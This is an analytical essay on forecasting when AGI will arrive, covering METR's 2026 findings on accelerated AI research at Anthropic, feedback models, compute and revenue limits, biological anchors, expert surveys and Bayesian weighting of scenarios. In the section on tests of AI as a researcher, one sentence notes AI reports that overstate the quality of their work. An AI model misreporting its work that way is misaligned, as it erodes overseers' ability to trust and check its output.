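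Some of the model's inputs come from data, including the growth of computing power, the slope of the capability index (15 points a year in August) and AI companies' revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points. The estimate of coding uplift comes partly from surveys of what staff believe. The other inputs are judgements, including the parameters that matter most for takeoff. The authors estimate that the best researcher at a company gets about four times as much from each experiment as the median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland had no figure to look up for how fast AI's taste improves, and Kokotajlo's estimate is 30% higher than Lifland's.

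In February 2026, Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time horizon study, published a simpler model that avoids some of these guesses. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes it as a simplified AI Futures Model that forecasts near-full automation of AI research. Kwa's model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't separate coding from taste. In the model, if AI can do a fraction f of the work, labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive, so automating half the work doubles productivity and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Kwa deliberately assumed that AI approaches full automation but never reaches it. His median forecast for 99% automation was late 2032.

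Kwa's model is easier to check, and it shows that very large gains in research output are possible without superhuman taste or a fully automated company. It is less useful for understanding takeoff because it leaves out the superhuman taste that drives the final stage of the larger model. Both models use data from before most of the 2026 acceleration.

### The November 2026 update

METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, with AI perhaps responsible for 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland and colleagues redid their forecasts within days. They calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. (Two to the power 0.8 is 1.74, and dividing the doubled pace by the 1.2 that would remain without AI gives 1.67.) Their August forecasts had put the probability of a multiplier of 1.7 or more in November 2026 below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most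 aggressive in the group. The group estimated that AI-driven acceleration was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

They then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff-reported productivity exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
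| Extend the growth in research speed-up per capability index point | July or December 2027 |
| Toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line method gives July or September, depending on how it treats uncertainty in the parameters. It leaves out any further speed-up from automation, so the early date comes entirely from the recent pace. The productivity method gives the latest date. Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the true date later, but growth may be faster than exponential, which would make it earlier. Davidson's result applies only if better software can sustain an explosion without more chips.

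Agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Several use Anthropic's own figures, and the others rely on the METR report. Mother Jones quotes one sceptic's complaint that the redacted report "is missing too much". If Anthropic's figures are misleading, most of the estimates in the table would shift together.

The group arrived at February 2027, only three months after the update, by running its existing model and discarding every run that didn't match the multiplier. In most of the remaining runs, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and automation then sped up progress further. When the group also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because progress accelerates less steeply in those runs.

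This kind of filtering works if the model's structure is right and only its parameters were off. But so few runs passed that it is at least as plausible that the model is missing a cause. If something outside the model produced part of the speed-up, the filtered runs will include that part in the effect of AI's research ability and project it forward. Halstead had suggested one possible cause in August: companies might have a backlog of pretraining improvements that would put 2026 above trend, and the model's input data had not been updated since December 2025.

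The authors considered changing the model's parameters and its structure. Their leading explanations for the miss include how the model treats coding that is almost fully automated, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Without knowing why the model missed, it is hard to judge how much to trust its corrected output.

Small errors in the multiplier also grow quickly. If the AI-driven part of the pace rose from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, for a multiplier of 1.7, and keeps growing at that rate, AI will be advancing nearly 10 times as fast as it once did by November 2027. Over the preceding year, it will have made about four years of progress at the old pace. If the November multiplier was 1.4, the same calculation gives a pace of 2.6 and just under two years of progress. Both multipliers are well within METR's range.

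Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study. According to Mother Jones, she thinks the debate urgently needs much more and better concrete evidence.

Overall, the authors forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 and a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. These forecasts are later than the February result. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks people should have made a large part of this revision months earlier, based on what the companies had already said about their internal pace. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

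### Tadepalli's case against 2027

The most detailed reply is *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* by Tadepalli (2026), an economist who at first endorsed METR's result. Tadepalli argues that the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments could explain much of what the update attributes to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large cause, but not faster growth in this experimental compute. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, experimental compute growing at twice its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, everything else would account for the remaining factor of 1.6.

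Tadepalli thinks such growth is extremely likely. When AI makes researchers more productive, each can use more chips, so a sensible company buys more. AI therefore indirectly increases compute, but a forecaster still has to separate AI progress from compute growth, because AI can keep improving after a company reaches its spending limit.

He also doubts the productivity figures. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them 12 times as fast, and he had used 7 in an earlier calculation. He now points out that a true 7-fold gain would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. This follows if doubling everyone's speed is worth quadrupling the staff, since people working side by side duplicate effort. A 7-fold gain in speed is then worth 49 times the staff, so about 2% of the researchers with the models could match all of them without.

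OpenAI asked its researchers about this kind of trade. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to keep frontier AI. By the same rule, that implies a speed gain of only about 1.3 times, and an overall speed-up from AI of 1.10 to 1.12 times.

This is a better question than asking people for a multiple, because it makes them consider what they would lose. But the alternative OpenAI offered was GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, rather than working without AI. The answers therefore leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and they come from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher than 1.12, though not much higher. The conversion from labour to progress is also unsettled. Tadepalli's earlier calculation turned a 7-fold gain into an overall speed-up of 1.6, while Redwood Research's guess would put it above 2.

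Google DeepMind's recovery is his evidence from outside the two companies. Gemini 4 was competitive by November, though Google's public models had been clearly behind six months earlier. If better internal models were the main thing speeding up research, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. Google may have caught up by spending more or by finding a good idea, and outsiders can't see how large the gap between internal models remains. Still, its recovery is hard to reconcile with a feedback loop that already dominates progress.

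Tadepalli's strongest objection concerns the stage after AI research is automated. The AI Futures Model treats the move from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI as more of the same research. People with longer timelines usually dispute this, because they think AI will need data from the outside world to master work whose results are hard to judge. METR's report covers only AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. The AI Futures Model itself describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. A forecaster can accept a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 or 2028 and still reasonably put AGI years later.

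### Tests of AI as a researcher

Research taste has so much influence in these models that direct tests of it deserve more weight than another extrapolation. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks whose results can be checked. P-Zero's work led Lifland to raise his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves.

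Parity with experts would be consistent with the runs that passed the November filter, in which AI usually had a median researcher's taste by September. Parity is not enough for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which has to match the best human. Checkable tasks also cover only part of a researcher's work, which includes finding a problem worth solving and judging results that are hard to verify.

Coding uplift has become harder to measure directly. METR found that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers, and its follow-up study suggests that newer models speed developers up materially. But METR now considers its randomized trials unreliable, partly because some developers refused to take part or withheld work they expected AI to speed up, so the true gain was probably larger than the raw data showed.

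Halstead also thinks it plausible that AI's alignment and its judgement about what is true will delay an Automated Coder more than its technical skill will. If alignment and judgement improve more slowly than technical skill, coding uplift will grow more slowly too. The equation leaves out the effort of checking AI output. People have to check it when an AI's conclusions are unreliable or its reports overstate the quality of its work, and more agents produce more output to check.

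An AI with expert-level taste on checkable problems would speed up research considerably, but people would still be responsible for some of the most valuable steps. This is more consistent with a pace multiplier somewhere above 1 than with a Superhuman AI Researcher in early 2027. A test in which AI had to choose its own problems and judge its own findings would be more informative than another point on the capability index.

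### Chips, power, money and data

Much of AI's progress so far has come from outside inputs. 80,000 Hours estimates that training compute grows more than fourfold a year, and that better algorithms make each unit of compute about three times as effective. Together they multiply effective compute by 12 each year. At this rate, by around 2028 a company could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, the same increase that separated GPT-4 from GPT-2. Amodei projected that a model of that size would cost about $10 billion, which the largest technology companies can afford.

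The next increase of that size would be much harder to pay for. At the same rates, it would take another five years and about 1,000 times as much computing power. Even if chips became ten times cheaper in the meantime, one training run would cost around $1 trillion.

Electricity and chip production may impose a limit earlier. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2024) is the fullest estimate, though it is now over two years old. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, some 10,000 times GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. Power was the tightest constraint. Chip production would have allowed about 50,000 times GPT-4's compute, and data about 80,000 times. If Claude Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ calculations, as Forecasting AI Futures guesses, fourfold annual growth would reach the power limit early in 2030. A threefold error in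 that guess would move the date by less than ten months.

Power is also a political question. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors feared the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the construction of data centres.

Funding has kept up so far because revenue has grown even faster than compute. Todd finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. 80,000 Hours now puts revenue from frontier models at over $100 billion a year. Another thousandfold increase would make it roughly as large as the world economy. That would take about three and a third years at the 2026 rate, or four and a half at the 2025 rate. Revenue growth therefore has to slow by about 2030 or 2031, unless AI greatly enlarges the economy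 first.

The AI Futures Project expected growth to slow sooner. In August, its median estimate of the current rate was five- to sevenfold a year, below the tenfold that Anthropic had sustained for several years. Investors have become less confident, and 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that the main index of chip stocks had lost a quarter of its value in two months. This could slow the growth of compute well before electricity runs out.

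One source of fast growth has already ended. In 2024 reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute, so companies could expand it far faster than their total supply of chips. According to 80,000 Hours, it now uses most of that compute, and from here it can grow only about as fast as the chip supply.

Data looks like less of a bottleneck than it did a few years ago. A company can have a model attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them. When a computer can't check the answers, as with business strategy or good writing, AI has to grade the attempts, which takes more computing power and gives a less reliable signal. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to delay the step from automating AI research to automating all cognitive work than to delay the automation of AI research itself, which supports Tadepalli's objection.

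### AGI by about 2030, or slower progress

These limits are the basis of 80,000 Hours' argument that progress will slow significantly after about 2030 unless AI can sustain it by then.

According to the equation, without feedback, software's growth rate eventually falls in proportion to the growth rate of its inputs. If the growth rates of compute and research effort both fell to a third of today's, effective compute would eventually grow about 2.3-fold a year instead of 12-fold. A milestone three years away at today's pace would be nine years away at the slower one. Strong feedback would prevent this slowdown, because progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips when m exceeds β. The argument therefore depends partly on whether AI crosses that threshold before spending levels off.

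The date of the slowdown is less certain than the argument implies. The limits on power, chips and money might not arrive together, and a financial crash could slow progress in 2027. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that new sources of progress have appeared every couple of years. Reasoning models, for example, arrived just as many people thought AI was stalling. Even at a third of the present rate, growth would be fast compared with most technologies. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, it will probably be less likely to arrive in any given year after that than in the late 2020s, but AGI in the 2030s would become unlikely only after several more years of slow progress.

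## Justifying a forecast decades out

Extending today's trends can't produce a date like 2046 or 2066. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's time horizon would pass 80,000 hours, about a human career, in 2030. A forecaster who expects AGI much later needs a reason to expect the trend to slow, or a method that doesn't use the trend.

### Counting years of failure

The simplest such method counts failures. In the sunrise problem, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. His rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2).

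AI became a research field in 1956, so by 2026 researchers had gone 70 years without building AGI. By Laplace's rule, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 72. Over the next m years, the chance of continued failure is

71/72 × 72/73 × … = 71/(71 + m)

For 20 years this is 71/91, or 78%, so the chance of AGI is 22%. For 40 years it is 36%.

The problem is that with no record at all, the imaginary success and failure imply a 50% chance of success on the first attempt. In 1956 the rule would have given implausibly high odds of AGI, 50% within a year and 98% within 50 years.

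Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaced the 50% with a figure based on the history of technology. If the chance in the first year is 1/X, then after n years of failure the chance of AGI within m more years is

m / (X − 1 + n + m)

| Chance in the first year | Implied in 1956 for the next 50 years | From 2026, within 20 years | From 2026, within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
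| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 22% | 36% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 11% | 19% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 5% | 10% |
| 1/1,000 | 5% | 2% | 4% |

Davidson favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, after considering groups such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Seventy years of failure lower the central value only to 1/370, so they are weak evidence against AGI. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI in the next 20 years as low as 2% has to think that it already looked centuries away in 1956.

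Counting each year as one attempt at AGI gives 1975 the same weight as 2025. Davidson therefore also tried counting each 1% increase in researchers' total work as an attempt and, separately, each 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run. As of 2020, counting years gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting research raised this to 8%, because AI research was growing about 11% a year, compared with an average of 4.3% for American research as a whole. Counting compute raised it to 15%, partly because he also gave weight to a later starting date. His combined estimate was 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

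His cautious assumption was a training run about 2,200 times the size of GPT-3's by 2036. Compute has since grown much faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, already about 1,700 times GPT-3's.

Davidson's figures imply that the largest run grew 1.9-fold a year on average from 1956 to 2020, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives fivefold a year since then. If each equal percentage increase counts as one attempt, a year at the recent rate contains about as many attempts as 2.5 years at the old average. On a rough update, the 5% in the table would rise to 12% if fivefold growth lasted another 20 years, but only to 6% if growth fell back to the old average in 2030.

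By design, all these numbers exclude what AI can do. Davidson compared his forecaster to someone isolated since 1956 who hears each year only how much research took place and whether AGI has arrived. That person would not know that AI can write software. The calculation helps set a starting point, and it shows that a probability of a few per cent per decade needs no special evidence. But it would be a mistake to keep the 5% estimate after learning what has happened since 2020.

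### From the brain to a date

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The human brain shows that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. A forecaster who can estimate that amount can then estimate the date by working out when a company could afford it.

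Cotra's main calculation had four steps:

1. The brain does the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second.
2. Engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's, so a comparable AI model might need 10¹⁶.
3. A neural network of that size would need about 10¹³ training examples, judging by how data requirements had grown with model size.
4. If each example takes H seconds of experience, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × H, or 10²⁹ × H, calculations.

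Cotra's own estimates were about ten times higher because she used probability distributions at each step. H is the hardest part to estimate. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback within about a second, but one learning to run a research project might wait months for feedback on a decision. Cotra used three ranges for H and added three other comparisons, or "anchors". Epoch AI gives the median for each, assuming 2020 algorithms.

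| Anchor | Calculations needed |
|---|---|
| A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² |
| Neural network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Neural network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ |
| All nervous systems over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ |

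Cotra put 65% of her weight on the three feedback-based anchors, 5% on the lifetime anchor, 10% each on the genome and evolution anchors, and 10% on the possibility that all of them were too low.

She then projected how much computation companies could afford. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach about $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's output. The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

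The 12-day anchor is an example of how the dates are calculated. On these assumptions, $1 billion in 2025 would buy about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. Five years of better algorithms would make these equivalent to about 10²⁷ calculations at 2020 efficiency. The anchor requires about 30 million times as many. Together, the three trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, so it would reach that level in 19 years, in 2044. The limit on spending would add a year or two.

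### What happened to the inputs

Cotra's forecast of computing power was remarkably good. Grok 4, from 2025, used less than twice the amount implied by her assumptions.

Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was far too slow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, puts actual progress at threefold a year, compared with her 1.3-fold. Her main source was a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to match an older program halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time because she thought researchers would find it harder to improve a general system than to improve results on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this input.

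Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress moves the 12-day anchor from 2044 to about 2032. Total effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year, according to Astral Codex Ten, and using that rate from 2025 moves the date to 2030. John Crox made similar corrections to Davidson's later version of the model and also got about 2030.

Nobody knows which anchor is right, if any, so this agreement doesn't establish that AGI will arrive in 2030. Companies have already passed the median of the lifetime anchor without transforming the economy, which counts against that anchor but is little evidence against the higher ones. The choice of anchor matters more if progress slows. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs as much computation as evolution used, and expects effective compute to grow only 2.3-fold a year after 2030, would add 18 years and get 2048. Biological anchors can therefore still support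 a mid-century forecast, but only if the forecaster assumes AGI needs much more computation than Cotra thought most likely.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected forecasting AGI from biological comparisons. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to appear when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers use energy differently from brains. He argued that they use computation differently too. He also expected researchers to find a new approach to building AGI well before anyone could afford the computation that the larger anchors require.

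In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful. Training one enormous model is a brute-force route to AGI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on when AGI arrives, if companies keep spending and nothing else gets in the way. This use of the method is more defensible because Yudkowsky's objection, though strong against a precise date, is weaker against the claim that AGI is unlikely to need much more computation than evolution did.

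The blogger nostalgebraist made the criticism that has held up best. He argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two assumptions, chiefly that computation would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned in passing that the algorithm forecast had little support. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, added that Cotra should have used ranges, not single values, for important rates. Wider ranges would have put the probability of arrival before 2030 above 8%.

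### What experts say when asked

The 2023 AI Impacts survey gave even odds of machines doing every *task* by 2047, and even odds of their doing every *occupation* by 2116. The later date is based on 774 answers (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers 352 researchers, found a similar gap, so the gap of about 70 years was not a fluke of one sample.

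| Survey year | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap between the forecasts for occupations and tasks, because the occupations question told people to consider only what would be feasible. The people who answered that question had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that "every task" does not bring to mind.

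Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the tasks date also moved 13 years earlier and the occupations date 48 years earlier. ChatGPT's release in between was important news, but a well-founded estimate of the next century would not usually move by nearly half a century in one year.

The forecast date also depends heavily on how complete the automation has to be. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave even odds that AI could do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50.

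The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a newer source. The institute runs a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In April and May 2026, it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

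The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance of no AGI this century. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate, since each panellist gave a separate pair of answers. Panellists also weren't asked to assume that development continues freely, so their answers should include the chance of wars, crashes and bans. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no substantial slowdown, so political risks may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

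The same panel underestimated progress in 2026. The median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. In November, METR reported a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours, which would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours if the earlier fivefold ratio still holds.

This should make a reader somewhat less confident in 2050, but it isn't a reason to dismiss that date. Epoch AI surveyed people's forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and found that those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so one year's accuracy is weak evidence about anyone's long-range forecast.

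Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, give much earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 they put a 25% chance on AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions, while the expert panel requires AI to be better than people at every desk job, so the two groups may disagree less than the 17-year gap between their medians suggests.

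### Missing abilities

The most common reason given for a date like 2050 is that current AI lacks something essential. But one missing ability, even an important one, doesn't mean AGI is decades away. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that models can't learn on the job as a new employee does over several months, yet he gave even odds that AI would be able to do this by 2032.

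Several missing abilities might justify a forecast decades out. Suppose AI lacks three abilities needed for AGI, and each has an even chance of arriving within any ten years. If the three depend on separate discoveries, the chance of getting all three within ten years is 12.5%, and the median date is 23 years away. If one discovery would supply all three, the median is ten years.

The argument depends on whether the gaps in AI's abilities are independent. Reasoning models improved at mathematics, coding and puzzle-solving together, which suggests that many gaps close at once. Scores on the ARC puzzles also rose rapidly, so a present weakness may not last. But progress on problems with checkable answers is weaker evidence about skills such as managing people or judging an unusual situation, because these lack a clear training signal.

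Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, made the best-known quantitative case in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Around that time, he expected AI to be able to do all remote work by about 2045. He doubted that better software alone could produce an explosion in AI research, because researchers also need chips for experiments and real-world data. He also thought that AI's success at mathematics and programming made its progress look greater than it was, since tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and vice versa.

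Erdil's case concerns capability, and he doesn't expect AI's effects to be modest. Mechanize aims to automate work, and he expects very rapid economic growth once AI can do most of it. The acceleration at Anthropic in 2026 counts somewhat against his doubts about software, because AI seems to have sped up research more than long-timeline forecasters expected. The acceleration doesn't refute those doubts, since nobody has yet seen whether it can continue on a fixed supply of chips. His broader claim about real work fits the large gap between test results and what agents do inside AI companies.

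### Slow adoption and deliberate delay

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised work around the new machines, which took decades.

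Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about social effects. A system that met most definitions of AGI could exist in 2030 and still take until 2050 to transform hospitals, courts and schools. They also doubt that AI will far surpass human abilities, as talk of superintelligence assumes, and that part of their case is about capability. Readers who take the whole essay as a late date for AGI confuse social effects with capability. The finding that AI raised software releases far less than it raised coding supports their view of adoption, but it is weak evidence of what the next model will be able to do.

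Slow adoption could still delay AGI indirectly. If customers take ten years to reorganise, AI companies' revenue may grow too slowly to pay for larger training runs.

Governments or companies could also slow AI on purpose. A pause of six months delays AGI by about six months at most, and by less if researchers save up ideas to use afterwards. Only a lasting restriction could move the date by decades, and much depends on what it covers. The corrected version of Cotra's 12-day anchor allows a rough comparison, starting from the beginning of 2027:

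| Restriction | Growth in effective compute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7-fold a year | 2030 |
| No larger training runs, algorithms improve as before | 3-fold a year | 2034 |
| No larger training runs, algorithms improve at Cotra's original rate | 1.3-fold a year | 2056 |

In this calculation, a cap on the size of training runs delays AGI by about four years. A cap that also slows research into algorithms delays it by about 25 years. The middle row probably understates the delay, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that everyone complies with the cap.

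Human cloning shows that a long delay is possible. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and three decades later nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. Many countries banned the practice, and few people wanted it. AI offers far more profit and military advantage, so similar bans would be much harder to maintain. A forecaster can reasonably cite a possible slowdown to justify some probability of AGI arriving in the 2040s or 2050s, but should state how likely restrictions are and how long they would last.

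### How early forecasts have done

The most famous early predictions were much too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. That deadline passed four decades ago. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions and found that more than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. A date about 20 years away is close enough to interest people but too distant for anyone to check soon, so its popularity is not evidence that it is right.

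Forecasts of hardware did better. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine would need 10¹³ calculations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Graphics cards under $1,000 had passed it by 2020. In his essay, Yudkowsky treats the book as a failed prediction of AGI in 2010. But Moravec also wrote of human equivalence in 40 years, and the resulting date of 2028 is close to many current forecasts. Readers still disagree about which date he meant.

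More recent forecasts may turn out to be too late instead. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, the tasks date from the 2016 and 2022 surveys of researchers will have been nearly 30 years too late, and Cotra's median about 20 years too late. If it arrives after 2050, today's shortest forecasts will have been too early, as Simon's was. Errors of 20 years or more have been normal for this kind of forecast, so someone whose best guess is 2050 should still take AGI by 2030 seriously, and vice versa.

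## Combining the evidence into probabilities and revising them

Trend lines, feedback models and expert surveys give dates from 2027 to mid-century, and nobody can yet show which method is right. A forecaster can describe several scenarios, give each a weight and average their probabilities instead of picking one method. New evidence then changes the weights.

### Mixing several pictures of the future

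If picture i has weight wᵢ and implies a chance Pᵢ(y) of AGI by year y, the combined chance is

P(y) = w₁P₁(y) + w₂P₂(y) + w₃P₃(y)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to a steady trend, 20% to acceleration driven by AI's own research, and 30% to a slowdown, perhaps because chips and money run short around 2030. The table uses invented chances of AGI arriving by the end of each year.

| Picture | Weight | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2060 |
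|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 50% | 5% | 30% | 75% | 95% | 98% |
| AI-driven acceleration | 20% | 60% | 85% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Slowdown | 30% | 1% | 5% | 15% | 40% | 65% |
| Mixture | | 15% | 34% | 61% | 79% | 88% |

A forecast can have both an early median and a long tail. The mixture's median is around the end of 2033, but 12% of the probability falls after 2060 or on "never", and about nine-tenths of that 12% comes from the slowdown scenario. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the slowdown to acceleration would bring the median forward to about the end of 2030 and still leave a 9% chance of no AGI by 2045.

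Averaging the dates instead of the probabilities gives a worse answer. The three pictures have medians of about 2033, 2028 and 2051, and their weighted average is 2037, more than three years after the mixture's median.

Mixing also makes a forecast less dependent on one doubtful number. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa notes that a single parameter of the AI Futures Model, which governs whether time horizons grow superexponentially, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was combining three estimates of that date, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, and each author chose the weights. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement should count for only a little, because the same people chose the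 inputs for all three and acknowledged that they might have unintentionally leaned towards their existing views.

The pictures may also all be wrong. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. This has roughly the same effect as adding another picture, with a weight of 11–14%, in which the Automated Coder doesn't arrive before 2035.

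### A worked update

Now suppose the forecaster reads a report that AI progress has doubled in pace. For each picture, the forecaster estimates a likelihood, the chance that such a report would appear if that picture were true. The forecaster then uses Bayes' rule to update the weights, multiplying each one by its picture's likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

| Picture | Weight before | Likelihood, reliable report | Weight after | Likelihood, less reliable report | Weight after |
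|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 50% | 5% | 20% | 20% | 41% |
| AI-driven acceleration | 20% | 50% | 78% | 50% | 41% |
| Slowdown | 30% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 18% |

For the reliable report, the three products are 0.025, 0.100 and 0.003, which add up to 0.128. Acceleration accounts for 0.100 of that, or 78%. The median date of AGI moves from the end of 2033 to early 2029, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 rises from 15% to 48%. With the less reliable report, the median moves only to mid-2031, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 rises only to 27%.

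The reliable and less reliable versions of the report each have a 50% chance of appearing if AI is accelerating its own development. The reliable version is ten times as likely to appear under acceleration as under a steady trend. The less reliable version is only two and a half times as likely, because it could more easily appear without acceleration.

### How far redacted evidence should move anyone

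This example is based on METR's report on Anthropic. Because of the redactions, readers have to guess how often a group like METR would report a doubled pace when no lasting acceleration was under way.

Some facts make a false alarm less likely. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the result did not just confirm their existing beliefs. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". McCandlish wrote, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he is not an independent witness because he co-founded Anthropic, which is about to sell shares.

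There are also reasons for caution. According to Infobae, METR admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic have doubts about how to interpret the data. METR's view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and that detail could also change the views of readers who haven't seen it.

The redactions are weak evidence either way, because Anthropic would want to hide both the cause of a real speed-up and ordinary trade secrets from its rivals.

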